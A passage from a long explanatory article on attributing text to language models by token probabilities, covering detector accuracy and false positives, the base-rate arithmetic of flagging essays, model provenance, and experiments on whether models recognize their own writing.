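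Models still had an advantage on text from their own family. For text by OPT-6.7B, the other OPT models scored 0.87 to 0.89, while GPT-Neo-125M scored 0.86 and a GPT-2 model of similar size scored 0.84. Mireshghallah and colleagues suggest that training data explains this order, since OPT and GPT-Neo were both trained on a large text collection that GPT-2 didn't use. But the GPT-2 model scored only 0.07 below OPT-6.7B itself.

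*Improving Argument Saliency Coverage in Small LLMs for Long Legal Opinion Summarization* shows a similar pattern with newer models.

In a 2026 paper, four small models scored summaries of legal opinions. Human experts wrote some of the summaries, and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-14B, a larger model from the scorers' own family, wrote the others. Depending on the scorer, the median perplexity was 9.7 to 19.3 for Qwen3-14B's summaries, 13.6 to 28.8 for GPT-5-mini's and 34.1 to 76.5 for the experts'. The writing model's family affected perplexity, but less than whether a person or a model wrote the summary.

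Low surprisal under a single model is therefore poor evidence that the model wrote the text. Judging authorship by OPT-125M's score alone would attribute much of ChatGPT's writing to OPT-125M. The attribution test can still get good results because it compares different models' scores on the same text. Two models' scores can both separate a text from human writing even when the text is consistently less surprising under one model than the other.

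Text from different models varies more than these results might suggest. In *On the Zero-Shot Generalization of Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, Pu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers on labelled examples instead of using a model's probabilities. Classifiers trained on a medium-sized model's text usually worked on text from a larger model in the same family, but those trained on the larger model's text worked less well on the medium-sized model's. No classifier worked on all 13 sources. When the researchers trained one on every source except GPT-3 and GPT-4, its accuracy on a balanced set of GPT-4 and human news articles was 43%, worse than guessing.

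### Fine-tuned models

Many models are modified copies of others. Developers fine-tune an existing model by training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as customer service conversations. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) starts from the observation that fine-tuning usually changes a model only a little. The divergence between parent and copy is then small, so by the lower bound on error rates, a short text may not contain enough evidence to show which one wrote it.

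Heavier fine-tuning causes a different mistake if the fine-tuned model isn't on the list of candidates. Suppose someone fine-tunes source B until it writes exactly like C, and an examiner who knows only A and B tries to identify the parent. The new model's text averages 0.745 bits under A and 1.363 under B, so choosing the lowest log-perplexity wrongly identifies A as the parent. This can happen because Gibbs' inequality guarantees the lowest expected log-perplexity only for the model that wrote the text.

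Foley, Rawat and colleagues (2023), in *Matching Pairs*, tried to trace ten fine-tuned models to their ten base models. They prompted the fine-tuned models and calculated the perplexity of the replies under each base model. This method correctly identified one base model, no better than expected by chance. They attribute this to repetitive replies, which have low perplexity whichever model wrote them. Checking how often a fine-tuned model and a base model gave identical replies identified five, and the best of the trained classifiers identified eight.

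Someone who can send prompts to the suspected model can gather much more evidence than a single text provides. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* sends the same prompts to two models, counts how often their outputs match, and tests whether that count exceeds the count for the most similar unrelated model. *Stemma* (2026) also queries the suspected model, but needs only its written replies, along with the original model's next-token scores. It counts two models as related if they are identical or if one derives from the other, so a positive result doesn't distinguish the original from its copies.

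### Models trained on another model's answers

In distillation, developers train a "student" model on answers written by a "teacher" model, which may belong to another company. This training raises the probabilities the student assigns to text like the teacher's. The better it works, the closer the two models' log-perplexities on a given answer, and the harder it is to tell which model wrote it.

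*Who Taught You That?* (2025) tried to identify which teacher model a student model was trained on, and found that neither perplexity nor the similarity between the two models' outputs was reliable enough. Patterns in the order of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech worked better, identifying teachers at well above the chance rate of 20%. According to the paper, there is considerable room for improvement, and it is unclear how useful this accuracy would be in practice.

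*Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also uses recurring sentence patterns and no token probabilities. Its method, SCOUT, builds a profile of each candidate teacher and compares the student's distance from each profile with the distances between the candidates. It can decline to name a teacher. The paper reports that SCOUT consistently identified the teachers of publicly released models, even after developers had trained the students further. The teacher's sentence patterns appeared in the student during distillation and persisted through later training on human preferences and rewards.

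If a student model keeps its teacher model's writing patterns, finding those patterns in a text is evidence for both models, which makes it harder to tell which one wrote it.

### Current commercial models

An examiner can't run the exact attribution test on most leading chatbots, because their token probabilities are hidden. The examiner can instead score the text with open models and see which one assigns it the highest probability, but if one of those chatbots wrote the text, the author isn't among the models being compared.

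*Who's Behind the Text?* (2026) proposes a likelihood-based framework for the more modest task of identifying the model family, such as GPT, Claude or Gemini, that produced a text. Every version from GPT-3 to GPT-6 counts as GPT. The framework uses training texts from known families. It also covers new texts from an unfamiliar kind of prompt or from a version that the training texts didn't include.

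Naming only the model family avoids having to tell one release from the next. Distillation can still make this difficult, because one company's model may have learned to write from the answers of another company's model.

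## When do the probabilities mislead?

A detector wrongly flags a person's text when it has token probabilities typical of machine writing. This can happen with text that the scoring model has memorized and with writing that keeps to common phrases. A detector misses machine text when the distribution that produced the text differs too much from the one used to score it. Sampling settings, hidden instructions and editing can all cause this difference.

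### Memorized text

Some human texts, such as national constitutions and software licenses, occur so often in training data that a model can reproduce them word for word. Suppose a model has memorized a 500-token passage from one of them. At every position it gives the correct next token a probability of 0.999 and ten other tokens 0.0001 each. The surprisal is then about 0.001 bits per token and the entropy about 0.015 bits. Radvand and colleagues' detection test attributes a text to a model if these two numbers nearly match, so it would attribute the passage to this model. A longer excerpt wouldn't help, because the surprisal and entropy would nearly match on the extra tokens too.

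Given the opening words, the model would reproduce all 500 tokens about 61% of the time. The test correctly shows that the model would readily produce the passage, but a person wrote it.

Hans and colleagues ran Binoculars on 11 texts that a model might have memorized. Binoculars flags texts that score below 0.901, and three of the 11 did. The table shows those three and three of the others.

| Text | Log-perplexity | Log cross-perplexity | Score |
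|---|---|---|---|
| US Constitution | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| "I Have a Dream" speech | 1.00 | 1.23 | 0.81 |
| Passage from the *Cosmos* series | 2.39 | 2.83 | 0.85 |
| "Blowin' in the Wind" | 1.12 | 1.22 | 0.92 |
| *A Tale of Two Cities*, first chapter | 2.72 | 2.75 | 0.99 |
| "To Fall in Love with You" | 3.30 | 3.27 | 1.01 |

Dividing by the cross-perplexity doesn't stop the Constitution from being misclassified as machine-written. The expected surprise at each position is already low, and the actual words are even less surprising. Of the two Bob Dylan songs, the famous one has about a third of the log-perplexity of the one he never released, and Binoculars only just classified the famous one as human. The Dickens chapter shows that fame alone doesn't produce a false alarm. These 11 texts are too few to estimate an error rate.

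Binoculars measures how likely a similar model would be to generate a text, and Hans and colleagues argue that flagging memorized text, such as the US Constitution, is consistent with that. They consider this acceptable for finding plagiarism. It would be harmful if a developer used the detector to remove machine writing from training data, because the detector would also remove the Constitution.

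Quotations are the main risk when examining an essay. If 400 tokens of a student's own writing average 3 nats and 100 tokens quoted from the Constitution average 0.67, the quotation lowers the essay's average to 2.53. Removing long quotations before scoring avoids this.

### Formulaic prose and non-native writers

People also write predictable text without copying anything. Contracts and patents are predictable because of their genre, and comparing surprisal with entropy corrects for much of that. The comparison doesn't correct for a writer who habitually chooses the most common phrase. In the kettle example, "on" has a surprisal of 1 bit after "The kettle is", while the entropy is 1.75 bits. A person who chooses the most likely word throughout an essay produces text that is less surprising than expected, which is what Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars flag.

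People writing in a second language may choose predictable words more often, because they know fewer words and idioms. Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested seven widely used detectors on 91 essays written for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders (*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, 2023). The detectors were nearly perfect on the American essays but flagged an average of 61% of the TOEFL essays as AI-generated. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector and 18 by all seven. Those 18 had significantly lower perplexity than the other TOEFL essays, which is consistent with the detectors penalizing a limited range of expression.

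The comparison between the TOEFL essays and the American ones doesn't isolate the effect of writing in a second language. The TOEFL essays came from a Chinese educational forum and the American essays from a competition on automated grading, so the groups differed in age and task as well as language. Exam candidates may also rely on rehearsed phrases, which would lower perplexity however well they knew English. Whatever the cause, an innocent candidate would have faced the same accusation.

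Hans and colleagues responded by testing Binoculars on essays from EssayForum, a website where non-native speakers work on their academic writing. Binoculars correctly classified 99.67% of the essays as human, and the same percentage of versions with corrected grammar. The low error rate is good evidence that the bias isn't inevitable. The comparison with corrected versions is weaker evidence, because correcting grammar leaves most of a writer's vocabulary and phrasing in place. The essays also differed from those in Liang and colleagues' set, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the detector.

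A low overall false positive rate can hide a high rate in a small group. Suppose a detector flags 100 of 10,000 human-written essays, a rate of 1%. If language learners wrote 150 of the essays and the detector flags 61% of those, they account for 92 of the 100 false alarms. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) still list non-native writing as a known source of uneven false alarms, and add that professional editing can also change how often detectors flag a manuscript.

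### Sampling settings and hidden instructions

The average surprisal of a model's own text matches the model's entropy only when the examiner scores the text with the distribution that produced it. Temperature changes that distribution. So does top-p, a common setting that keeps only the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.75, only "on" and "boiling" remain after "The kettle is", with rescaled probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. Tokens sampled this way have an average surprisal of 1.33 bits under the original distribution, whose entropy is 1.75 bits.

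Sampling settings that lower a text's surprisal, such as a low temperature, make the text easier to catch with a detector that looks for low surprisal. But they can also cause a test for whether a particular model wrote the text to reject that model's own work. If the test has a tolerance of 0.3 bits, this happens when the text's surprisal is more than 0.3 bits below the value the test expects.

Raising the temperature can make text harder to detect with either perplexity or Fast-DetectGPT. *Detecting Machine-Generated Long-Form Content with Latent-Space Variables* (Tian, Pan and Peng, 2024) tested both methods on film synopses, news articles and introductions to scientific papers written by Llama 3 and GPT-4, using GPT-Neo-2.7B to score the texts. When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1, the AUROC on synopses fell from 0.98 to 0.54 for perplexity and from 0.99 to 0.75 for Fast-DetectGPT.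 The effect depended on the kind of text, since Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC on news was 0.99 at both temperatures.

A temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, is not unusual, and some companies now allow few other settings. The eight GPT-5-series models in Nakajima and Mizuno's study accepted only the default of 1, and recent Claude models reject lower temperatures. Text from these models can still have low surprisal, because instruction training itself reduces a model's entropy.

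Hidden context can also make the probabilities misleading. Companies usually place a system prompt, a set of instructions that the user doesn't see, before the conversation. Many current models also generate reasoning before they answer. Both affect the probabilities of the answer, so an outside examiner, who has neither, will calculate different probabilities from the ones the model used when it wrote the text.

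If a system prompt makes model A write exactly as source B does, an examiner who doesn't have the prompt will reject A's text just as they would reject B's, and wrongly conclude that A didn't write it. A detector that tests only whether a machine wrote the text may do better. Binoculars, one such detector, lost little accuracy when Llama 2 wrote like a pirate. But an odd request can still produce text that a simple perplexity threshold misclassifies, as happened with the capybara paragraph.

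### When machine text is more surprising than human text

Perplexity detectors assume that machine text is more predictable than human text. In *Detecting the Machine*, Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) present data that fit this assumption, although they report a "polarity inversion" in the signal. They used three sizes of GPT-2 and two of GPT-Neo to score answers by ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and Mistral-7B-Instruct, along with human answers of similar length. The machine answers' median perplexity was 0.24 to 0.45 times that of the human answers. Under GPT-2 XL, for example, it was 6.4 for ChatGPT's answers and 26.4 for the human ones.

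The inversion appears only if a program treats high perplexity as the sign of machine text. Correcting the direction of the score turns an AUROC of 0.09 into 0.91. Baidya and colleagues say the perplexity is low because training pushes modern models toward probable, fluent text. Detectors have relied on that pattern for years. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), which uses Llama 3 8B to calculate likelihoods, also treats high likelihood as the sign of AI text. Sampling probably contributed to the result for Mistral, which wrote at a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.9.

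With corrected scores, the AUROCs ranged from 0.89 to 0.93, and the smallest models used for scoring did about as well as the largest. These figures are for question-and-answer text written by two older models, so they are poor evidence of how well the method works on current ones.

A real reversal occurs when the machine text has higher perplexity than the human text. Tian and colleagues produced one by having the models write an outline, expand it into an article and then revise it. GPT-Neo assigned higher perplexity to the finished synopses and news articles than to human ones. A detector that flagged low perplexity would have had an AUROC of 0.16 on the synopses and 0.12 on the news. Tang and colleagues found the same reversal in texts by GPT-OSS-20B, a more recent model.

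Even an examiner who knows that the direction can reverse usually can't tell which direction applies. When Tian and colleagues combined machine texts produced in six ways, perplexity had an AUROC between 0.57 and 0.65, and Fast-DetectGPT between 0.65 and 0.75. Some machine texts were more predictable than human writing and others less, so no single threshold could separate machine texts from human ones. Longer texts helped only partly, with Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC on news rising from 0.56 at 128 tokens to 0.75 at up to 2,048.

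The order of events in the texts was still evidence of their origin. Tian and colleagues extracted the words that mark events, such as "quit" in a report of a resignation, and trained a small model on the order of these words in human writing. This model assigned lower probabilities to event sequences from machine texts. On the same mixture, a score based on these probabilities had an AUROC of 0.98 for synopses, 0.91 for news and 0.76 for scientific introductions. The program that extracts events was less reliable on the introductions.

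### Edited text

Editing mixes two writers' choices in one text. Suppose model A writes a text and a person with source B's habits replaces some of the tokens. If the tokens are independent, the average surprisal under A rises from 1.157 bits toward 1.899 in proportion to the share replaced. With 30% replaced, it is 1.38 bits, still below a threshold halfway between the two averages, which it reaches when half the text is replaced. In real writing, a changed word can also make the words after it less predictable, so a smaller share may be enough to reach the threshold.

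Editing by another model can have the opposite effect. If source C replaces 30% of A's tokens, the average surprisal falls to 1.03 bits. A detector that flags low surprisal is then more likely to flag the text, even though A wrote less of it and its surprisal has moved away from A's entropy.

Baidya and colleagues found a similar result with classifiers trained on labelled examples. After a small Qwen model lightly rewrote machine-written answers, AUROC rose in nine of ten combinations of classifier and dataset. They suggest that the rewriting added Qwen's patterns to the text. A second, heavier rewrite lowered AUROC below its original level in eight of the ten. Scores based on token probabilities can be more fragile. Paraphrasing the news articles that Tian and colleagues' models had planned and revised reduced Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC from 0.73 to about 0.5.

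Editing also makes it less clear what counts as a miss. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) counts a human text as AI prose if a language model has polished it at all. In one of the paper's datasets, the lightest polishing changes a median of only 2% of the words. The commercial detector Pangram labels a text AI-assisted only when the editing exceeds a threshold. A detector that labels a lightly corrected essay as human could therefore be right by Pangram's definition and wrong by the paper's. Neither label would show whether the writer broke a rule about using AI.

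### Why base models look human to some detectors

Most people who use a language model use an instruct model, so developers of detectors have good reason to concentrate on text from instruct models. In *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on text from base models too. They cut 256 human passages and 256 AI-generated ones to their first sentences, and had base and instruct versions of Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B continue them. They gave only the continuations to GPTZero and Pangram, two commercial detectors that report a probability of human authorship.

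The table shows the average probability for Llama's continuations of human sentences.

| Detector | Base model | Instruct model |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 96.7% | 30.3% |
| Pangram | 98.8% | 17.1% |

Similar gaps appeared for Qwen and for continuations of AI-generated sentences. Xu and colleagues conclude that current detectors respond more to traces of instruction training and to the surrounding text than to any feature common to all machine writing.

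GPTZero and Pangram are trained classifiers, so this result doesn't directly measure detection by token probabilities. Binoculars may have the same weakness, since text from its own base model scores about the same as human writing. But DetectGPT worked well on text from five base models when each model scored its own text. If the commercial detectors were trained mostly on chatbot text, they may not have learned to classify base-model text as machine writing.

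### Accuracy on current models

Nakajima and Mizuno provide the most direct test of the older probability-based detectors on recent models. They took 4,000 abstracts that the journal *PNAS* published between 2009 and 2018, long before ChatGPT, and had 23 models rewrite each one. The models came from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba and dated from June 2023 to August 2026. Each model reduced the abstract to its key points, then expanded them into a new abstract.

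With each detector's threshold set to flag 1% of a separate group of human abstracts, Fast-DetectGPT caught a median of 4.3% of the rewrites across the 23 models, and Binoculars caught a median of 2.5%. Their AUROCs were about 0.65 and 0.67, so a better threshold would not have helped much.

The detectors' age only partly explains these misses, because they missed more than two thirds of the rewrites by every model, including GPT-4 from 2023. Fast-DetectGPT had earlier done much better on GPT-4's news articles, stories and medical answers. Rewritten abstracts are probably harder to detect because they keep the subject matter and much of the technical language of the human originals, and because abstracts allow little freedom in wording.

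A trained classifier could still detect the rewrites. Nakajima and Mizuno trained one on rewrites by the same model whose text it would later judge, and it caught a median of 99.9% of that model's rewrites at the same false positive rate. The texts therefore contained plenty of evidence, and Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars had low detection rates because of what their scores measure.

Trained classifiers have a different weakness. They can fail on models that were built after the classifiers were trained. A classifier trained only on earlier models from the same company caught at least 85% of rewrites by 18 of the 20 models that had predecessors. It caught only 27% of those by GPT-5 and 4% by Muse-Glimmer, a Meta model released in August 2026. These two models also differed most in vocabulary from their nearest predecessors.

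Pangram had a milder form of the same problem. Version 3.3.2 flagged only one of 5,000 human abstracts, but the share of rewrites it missed ranged from 6.5% for GPT-5 to 79.8% for Muse-Glimmer. That share also varied by field, from 26.5% in the social sciences to 45.2% in the health sciences. Pangram has since retired that version.

Desai and colleagues tested the newer Pangram 4.1, along with general-purpose models that they asked to judge each text. Pangram flagged none of 9,687 human texts in English, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one. Each caught about 97% of texts that a model had written from its own ideas. Pangram's actual false positive rate on similar texts could still be as high as about 0.03%, at 95% confidence. One author works for Pangram Labs. The results are not directly comparable with those of Nakajima and Mizuno, whose rewrites were based on human abstracts.

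These studies weaken the case for Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars. Both may still work well on some chatbots and some kinds of text, but the accuracy reported in 2023 and 2024 can't be assumed to hold for an essay written with a current model. Trained classifiers and asking large models now give better results, but their success isn't evidence that token probabilities identify an author.

### How many flags are right?

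Even an accurate detector can produce many false accusations when few of the texts are machine-written. Suppose the suspected model wrote 50 of a university's 1,000 essays, and a detector catches 45 of those 50, or 90%. At a false positive rate of 1%, it also flags about 9.5 of the other 950, so 45 of its 54.5 flags, or 83%, are right. At a rate of 5%, it wrongly flags 47.5, and only 49% of its flags are right.

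The general formula, with b for the share of texts that the model wrote, is:

share of flags that are right = (b × detection rate) / [b × detection rate + (1 − b) × false positive rate]

The table applies different detector error rates to the same 1,000 essays. The third row uses the rates for Binoculars on rewritten abstracts, and the last uses the average false positive rate on the TOEFL essays.

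| Detection rate | False positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 45 | 9.5 | 83% |
| 90% | 5% | 45 | 47.5 | 49% |
| 2.5% | 1% | 1.25 | 9.5 | 12% |
| 90% | 61% | 45 | 582 | 7% |

The likelihood ratio of a flag is the detection rate divided by the false positive rate. For the first detector it is 90, so a flag raises the probability that a machine wrote the text from 5% to about 83%. For Binoculars on the abstracts it is 2.5, and a flag raises the same probability only to 12%. A detector that misses most machine text can still provide strong evidence when it flags something. Pangram 3.3.2 caught only 20% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, but its flags had a likelihood ratio of about 1,000 because it almost never flagged human abstracts.

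The absence of a flag may be very weak evidence that a person wrote the text. If Binoculars doesn't flag one of these texts, the probability that a machine wrote it falls only from 5% to 4.9%.

The share of correct flags also depends on whether the accusation is of using any chatbot or a particular one. Suppose that 100 of the 950 other essays came from different chatbots, and the detector flags 90% of those as well. At a false positive rate of 1% for the 850 human essays, it flags 45 essays by the suspected model, 90 by other chatbots and 8.5 by people. About 94% of the flagged essays are machine-written, but only 31% are by the suspected model. A student who used a permitted chatbot could then be accused of using a banned one.

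Running several detectors doesn't necessarily make an accusation safer. Nakajima and Mizuno combined 23 classifiers, each with a false positive rate of 1%, and flagged an abstract if any of them did. The combination flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. Requiring detectors to agree reduces false alarms, but if they respond to the same features, it does so by less than if their mistakes were independent. All seven detectors in Liang and colleagues' study flagged 18 of the 91 TOEFL essays, whereas independent mistakes would have led them to agree on about three at most.

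Anyone who uses a detector to accuse a person needs to know its false positive rate on similar writing by similar people, and needs some estimate of how common the offense is. The model's release date also matters, because the detection rate may have changed since the last test. Even if 83% of flags are correct, about one flagged student in six is innocent. Such a flag may justify looking at drafts or asking the student about the essay, but it is not enough for a finding of misconduct.

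Institutions already act on such flags. Nakajima and Mizuno report that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, used Pangram to screen position papers in 2026 and rejected 178 submissions without review, 18.4% of that track's total. If Pangram's false positive rate on those papers was 0.02%, as on the *PNAS* abstracts, the expected number of false flags among the roughly 970 submissions was about 0.2. At 1%, it would have been nearly ten.

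Accusations also arise outside formal screening. A writer who went on to win the Commonwealth Short Story Prize faced claims in May 2026 that the winning story was AI-generated. According to Desai and colleagues, the magazine *Granta*, which had published the story, investigated by asking Claude whether AI had written it. The author was later cleared of misconduct.

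## Do models use this signal when asked whether they wrote a text?

When *Granta* asked Claude about the prize-winning story, the magazine relied on Claude's written answer. A model that reads a text to answer a question calculates the same kind of token probabilities that a detector uses, but nothing in its design adds up the surprisals and makes the total available to the model. Its "yes" or "no" is just another predicted token, which may depend on the text's length, its tone or the label on the message.

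Surprisal affects how confidently a model continues a text. There is much less evidence that it determines the model's answers about authorship, even when relying on surprisal would have produced the right answer.

### A signal that Llama 3 mostly ignored

In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2024) gave the model two tasks. In one, it saw two texts and had to choose the one it had written. In the other, it saw a single text and had to say whether it had written it, yes or no. The texts were summaries of articles and continuations of existing documents, and the prompt included the original article or the document's opening.

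The table covers comparisons with human texts. The second column gives the share of pairs in which the model's own text had the lower perplexity. In the third column, a single-text answer counts as right if "yes" was more probable after the model's own text than after the human one. The last column gives the correlation, in the two-text task, between the ratio of the two texts' perplexities and the ratio of the probabilities of choosing each text.

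| Texts | Own text had lower perplexity | Single-text answers right | Correlation with choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| News highlights (CNN) | 80% | 57% | 0.04 |
| One-sentence summaries (XSum) | 54% | 61% | −0.01 |
| Wikipedia tasks (Dolly) | 64% | 52% | 0.06 |
| Continuations (SAD) | 99% | 66% | −0.04 |

The correlations are all close to zero. If the model relied on perplexity, they would be strongly negative, because it would be more likely to claim text with lower perplexity. Comparisons with text from other models gave correlations of at most 0.16, usually in the wrong direction. On the continuations, picking the text with the lower perplexity would have been right 99% of the time.

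These results are evidence that models don't simply rely on average surprisal. Models might still compare surprisal with entropy, a possibility Ackerman and Panickssery did not test.

The base version of the model was right between 48.5% and 50.3% of the time on single texts, which is no better than chance. A base model also calculates token probabilities, so having them is not enough for a model to recognize its own writing. Ackerman and Panickssery conclude that the instruct model probably learned during its later training what its own writing is like.

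The instruct model may have learned what assistants' writing is like in general. It often wrote longer texts than the other authors and used length as a cue. When the researchers trimmed all texts to the same length, the model could still tell its own texts from human ones, but it largely lost the ability to tell them from other models' texts.

Ackerman and Panickssery also examined the model's activations, the lists of numbers it calculates at each token and updates from layer to layer. They took the average difference in activations between texts the model had correctly classified as its own and texts it had correctly classified as written by others. Adding this difference to the activations in the middle layers made the model classify almost any text as its own, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. Removing it lowered the share of texts the model classified as its own from about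 50% to under 30%.

The texts that matched this direction most strongly were cheerful and conversational, while those at the opposite extreme were unpleasant or highly technical. Developers train assistants to write the first kind and avoid the second, so the direction may indicate that a text sounds like an assistant, whichever assistant wrote it.

### Lower entropy on a model's own answers

A model might react to its own text without being able to report that it wrote it. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) looked for such a reaction in the entropy of models' predictions. Five instruct models from different developers, with 27 to 72 billion parameters, answered the same 20 questions, such as how vaccines work. Each model then read all five sets of answers, formatted as its own side of a conversation. Each model's average entropy was lowest on its own answers.

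This result doesn't follow from Gibbs' inequality, which compares models on the same text. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B showed almost no difference between Llama's answers and the others, so the effect seems to come from later training.

How much lower a model's entropy is on its own text depends on what that text is compared with. Llama's median entropy was 0.02 nats on its own chat answers and 1.74 nats on ordinary web pages, but those texts also differ in subject, style and formatting. When all the texts answered the same questions, the largest models' average entropy was 0.1 to 0.4 nats lower on their own answers. The gap was smaller in smaller models and essentially absent in those with about 2 billion parameters.

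To find out when the effect appears, G. and Lindsey used OLMo-3 32B, a model whose developers publish versions from successive stages of training:

- The base model showed no difference between its own text and other models' text.
- After supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, entropy was lower on its own text only when the text appeared in the assistant's turn. In a user's turn or without chat formatting, it was higher.
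- After direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, entropy was lower on its own text in all three formats.
- After reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, the gap widened further.

Only the last stage trains the model on text it is generating at the time, so the effect doesn't require training on its own output. G. and Lindsey found this surprising. They suggest a feedback loop in which training makes a model more confident in the assistant's turn, so its text contains fewer surprising tokens, which makes it more confident still.

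### From surprisal to entropy

The feedback loop requires surprising input to raise a model's later uncertainty. To measure this, G. and Lindsey added one token at a time to a fixed context and recorded the entropy of the next prediction. If S is the surprisal of the added token, H the entropy before it and H′ the entropy after it, the results roughly followed a straight line:

(H′ − H) / H ≈ a × (S − H) / H + b

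The slope a measures how strongly entropy responds to a token that is more or less surprising than expected. It was similar for the instruct model in a chat and for both the instruct and base models reading web pages. The constant b was near zero for web pages and strongly negative in chats.

For example, suppose a = 0.5 and b = 0, which are invented values. The entropy after "The kettle is" was 1.75 bits. "Hot", with a surprisal of 3 bits, would then raise the entropy of the next prediction by 36%, and "on", with a surprisal of 1 bit, would lower it by 21%. With b = −0.2, as in a chat, "hot" would raise it by 16% and "on" would lower it by 41%.

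The negative constant is harder to interpret than the slope. G. and Lindsey made all the chat measurements at the first token of an answer, which often determines much of the rest. Some of the fall in entropy could therefore come from the token's position instead of from chat formatting.

The researchers also found directions in Llama's activations that tracked how surprising the latest token was. Pushing the activations toward high surprise raised the entropy of the model's predictions, and pushing them toward low surprise reduced it.

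### Detecting inserted text

Programmers can write the beginning of a model's answer, called a prefill, and have the model continue it. Researchers can then ask the model whether its answer began with a prefill, to test whether the model's explicit answer uses its internal record of surprisal.

G. and Lindsey paired open requests, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", with specific ones, such as "Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting". On the open requests, the instruct model kept returning to the same few topics, while the base model's choices varied more. They then made the answers to both kinds of request begin with the same words, such as "Haggis is". In all eight subject areas, the instruct model's entropy after this opening was higher when the request was open than when it was specific, while the base model showed the reverse.

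This fits the idea that the instruct model selects a topic before it writes its first word and becomes less certain when the text departs from that topic. The base model did not show the same pattern, as it should have if a specific request made any answer more predictable.

For the explicit test, the researchers told Llama 3.1 70B that there was a 50% chance of a prefill and asked for a verdict after it had answered. They then altered the stored activations that the model consults when it looks back at the user's request, replacing those for one request with those for its partner. They did this in two ways:

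1. The model answered an open request freely, and the researchers replaced the stored request with the specific one. The model's choice of topic no longer matched the request. In all eight areas, this could make it report a prefill that didn't exist.
2. The researchers inserted a haggis opening after the open request, then replaced the stored request with the one about haggis. In the five areas where the model had reliably detected short prefills, the probability of that verdict fell from between 0.56 and 0.99 to below 0.01 in four areas and to 0.16 in the fifth.

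The replacement worked even after the model had finished its answer and calculated every surprisal in it, and those values stayed the same. The researchers also split the replacement's effect into a part along the internal directions for entropy and surprisal and a remainder. The first part alone did not change the verdict, and the remainder reproduced the whole effect.

In this experiment, the model reached its verdict by comparing the answer's content with the request, and surprisal played no detectable part. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that models check text against their earlier intentions, and suggests that self-recognition might work this way. But a stand-alone essay comes with no stored request, so the result may not hold when a teacher asks a model whether it wrote one.

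A message's role label can also determine the answer, even when the model wrote none of the text. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) placed identical text in an assistant, user or system message and asked 25 open models who had written it. Seven models answered that they had written the text when it appeared in an assistant message, but that they had not when it appeared elsewhere. One of them, Qwen3.8-27B, answered "you", meaning the model itself, with a probability of 0.77 for assistant messages and at most 0.07 for the others. When the researchers edited the activations that marked the message as the assistant's, the models almost stopped answering that they had written it.

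### Claims about stand-alone text

The strongest case for a link between probabilities and explicit answers comes from *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026), a follow-up by one of the same researchers. G. showed Llama 3.1 70B Instruct single-sentence news summaries, about 30 for each kind of author, and measured the probability that it would answer "Me" when asked who wrote them.

The probability averaged 0.85 to 0.88 for summaries that the model had written at temperatures up to 1. It was near zero for human summaries and for memorized texts such as the Declaration of Independence. The model's entropy is very low on memorized text, so low entropy alone can't explain why it claims a text as its own.

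Llama was about as likely to claim summaries by its base model as its own. G. interprets this as the model recognizing text it could have produced. If so, an answer of "Me" may mean only that the model would have been likely to write the text.

G. then had the same model write summaries as 22 different characters, including a librarian, a pirate and a dragon. The ordinary assistant, with no character to play, judged who had written each one. For each character, G. calculated:

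entropy gap = average entropy as the assistant − average entropy as the character who wrote the text

The assistant claimed the text less often when this gap was larger (correlation −0.81 across the 22 characters). In an initial set of ten characters, the assistant gave "Me" a probability of 0.89 for the librarian's summaries and 0.05 for the pirate's. A pirate's vocabulary also makes its sentences easy to tell from an assistant's, so the correlation could arise because an unusual style affects both the entropy and the answer. The distance between the assistant's and the character's activations predicted the claims slightly better (correlation −0.88).

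### Is the model calculating a likelihood ratio?

G. suggests that the model may implicitly perform a version of the likelihood-ratio test. When asked whether it wrote a text, it would compare how probable the text is for the character it is playing with how probable it is for someone else. This could explain why the model denies writing the Declaration of Independence, since anyone quoting it would produce the same words.

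But the entropy gap is not a likelihood ratio, and the two can favor different models. In the three-token example, B's text averages 1.899 bits of surprisal under A and 1.571 under B, so the likelihood ratio favors B by 0.328 bits per token. A's entropy minus B's is 1.157 − 1.571 = −0.414 bits, which would wrongly suggest that A wrote the text. Unlike A's entropy, Llama's changes with the text it reads, so its two measures may agree more often, but a correlation with the entropy gap is still only indirect evidence of a correlation with the likelihood ratio.

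The suggestion must also specify who "someone else" is. G. tested this by having the model judge summaries while playing each character. If the model compared itself with the actual writer, its claims of authorship should depend on the difference between the judging character's entropy and the writer's. They did for characters close to the assistant, such as the professor, but not for the pirate or the dragon. For those two and other distinctive characters, a better predictor was how much lower the judging character's entropy was than the assistant's on the same text. G. proposes that when the model plays these characters, it uses the assistant as the default "someone else".

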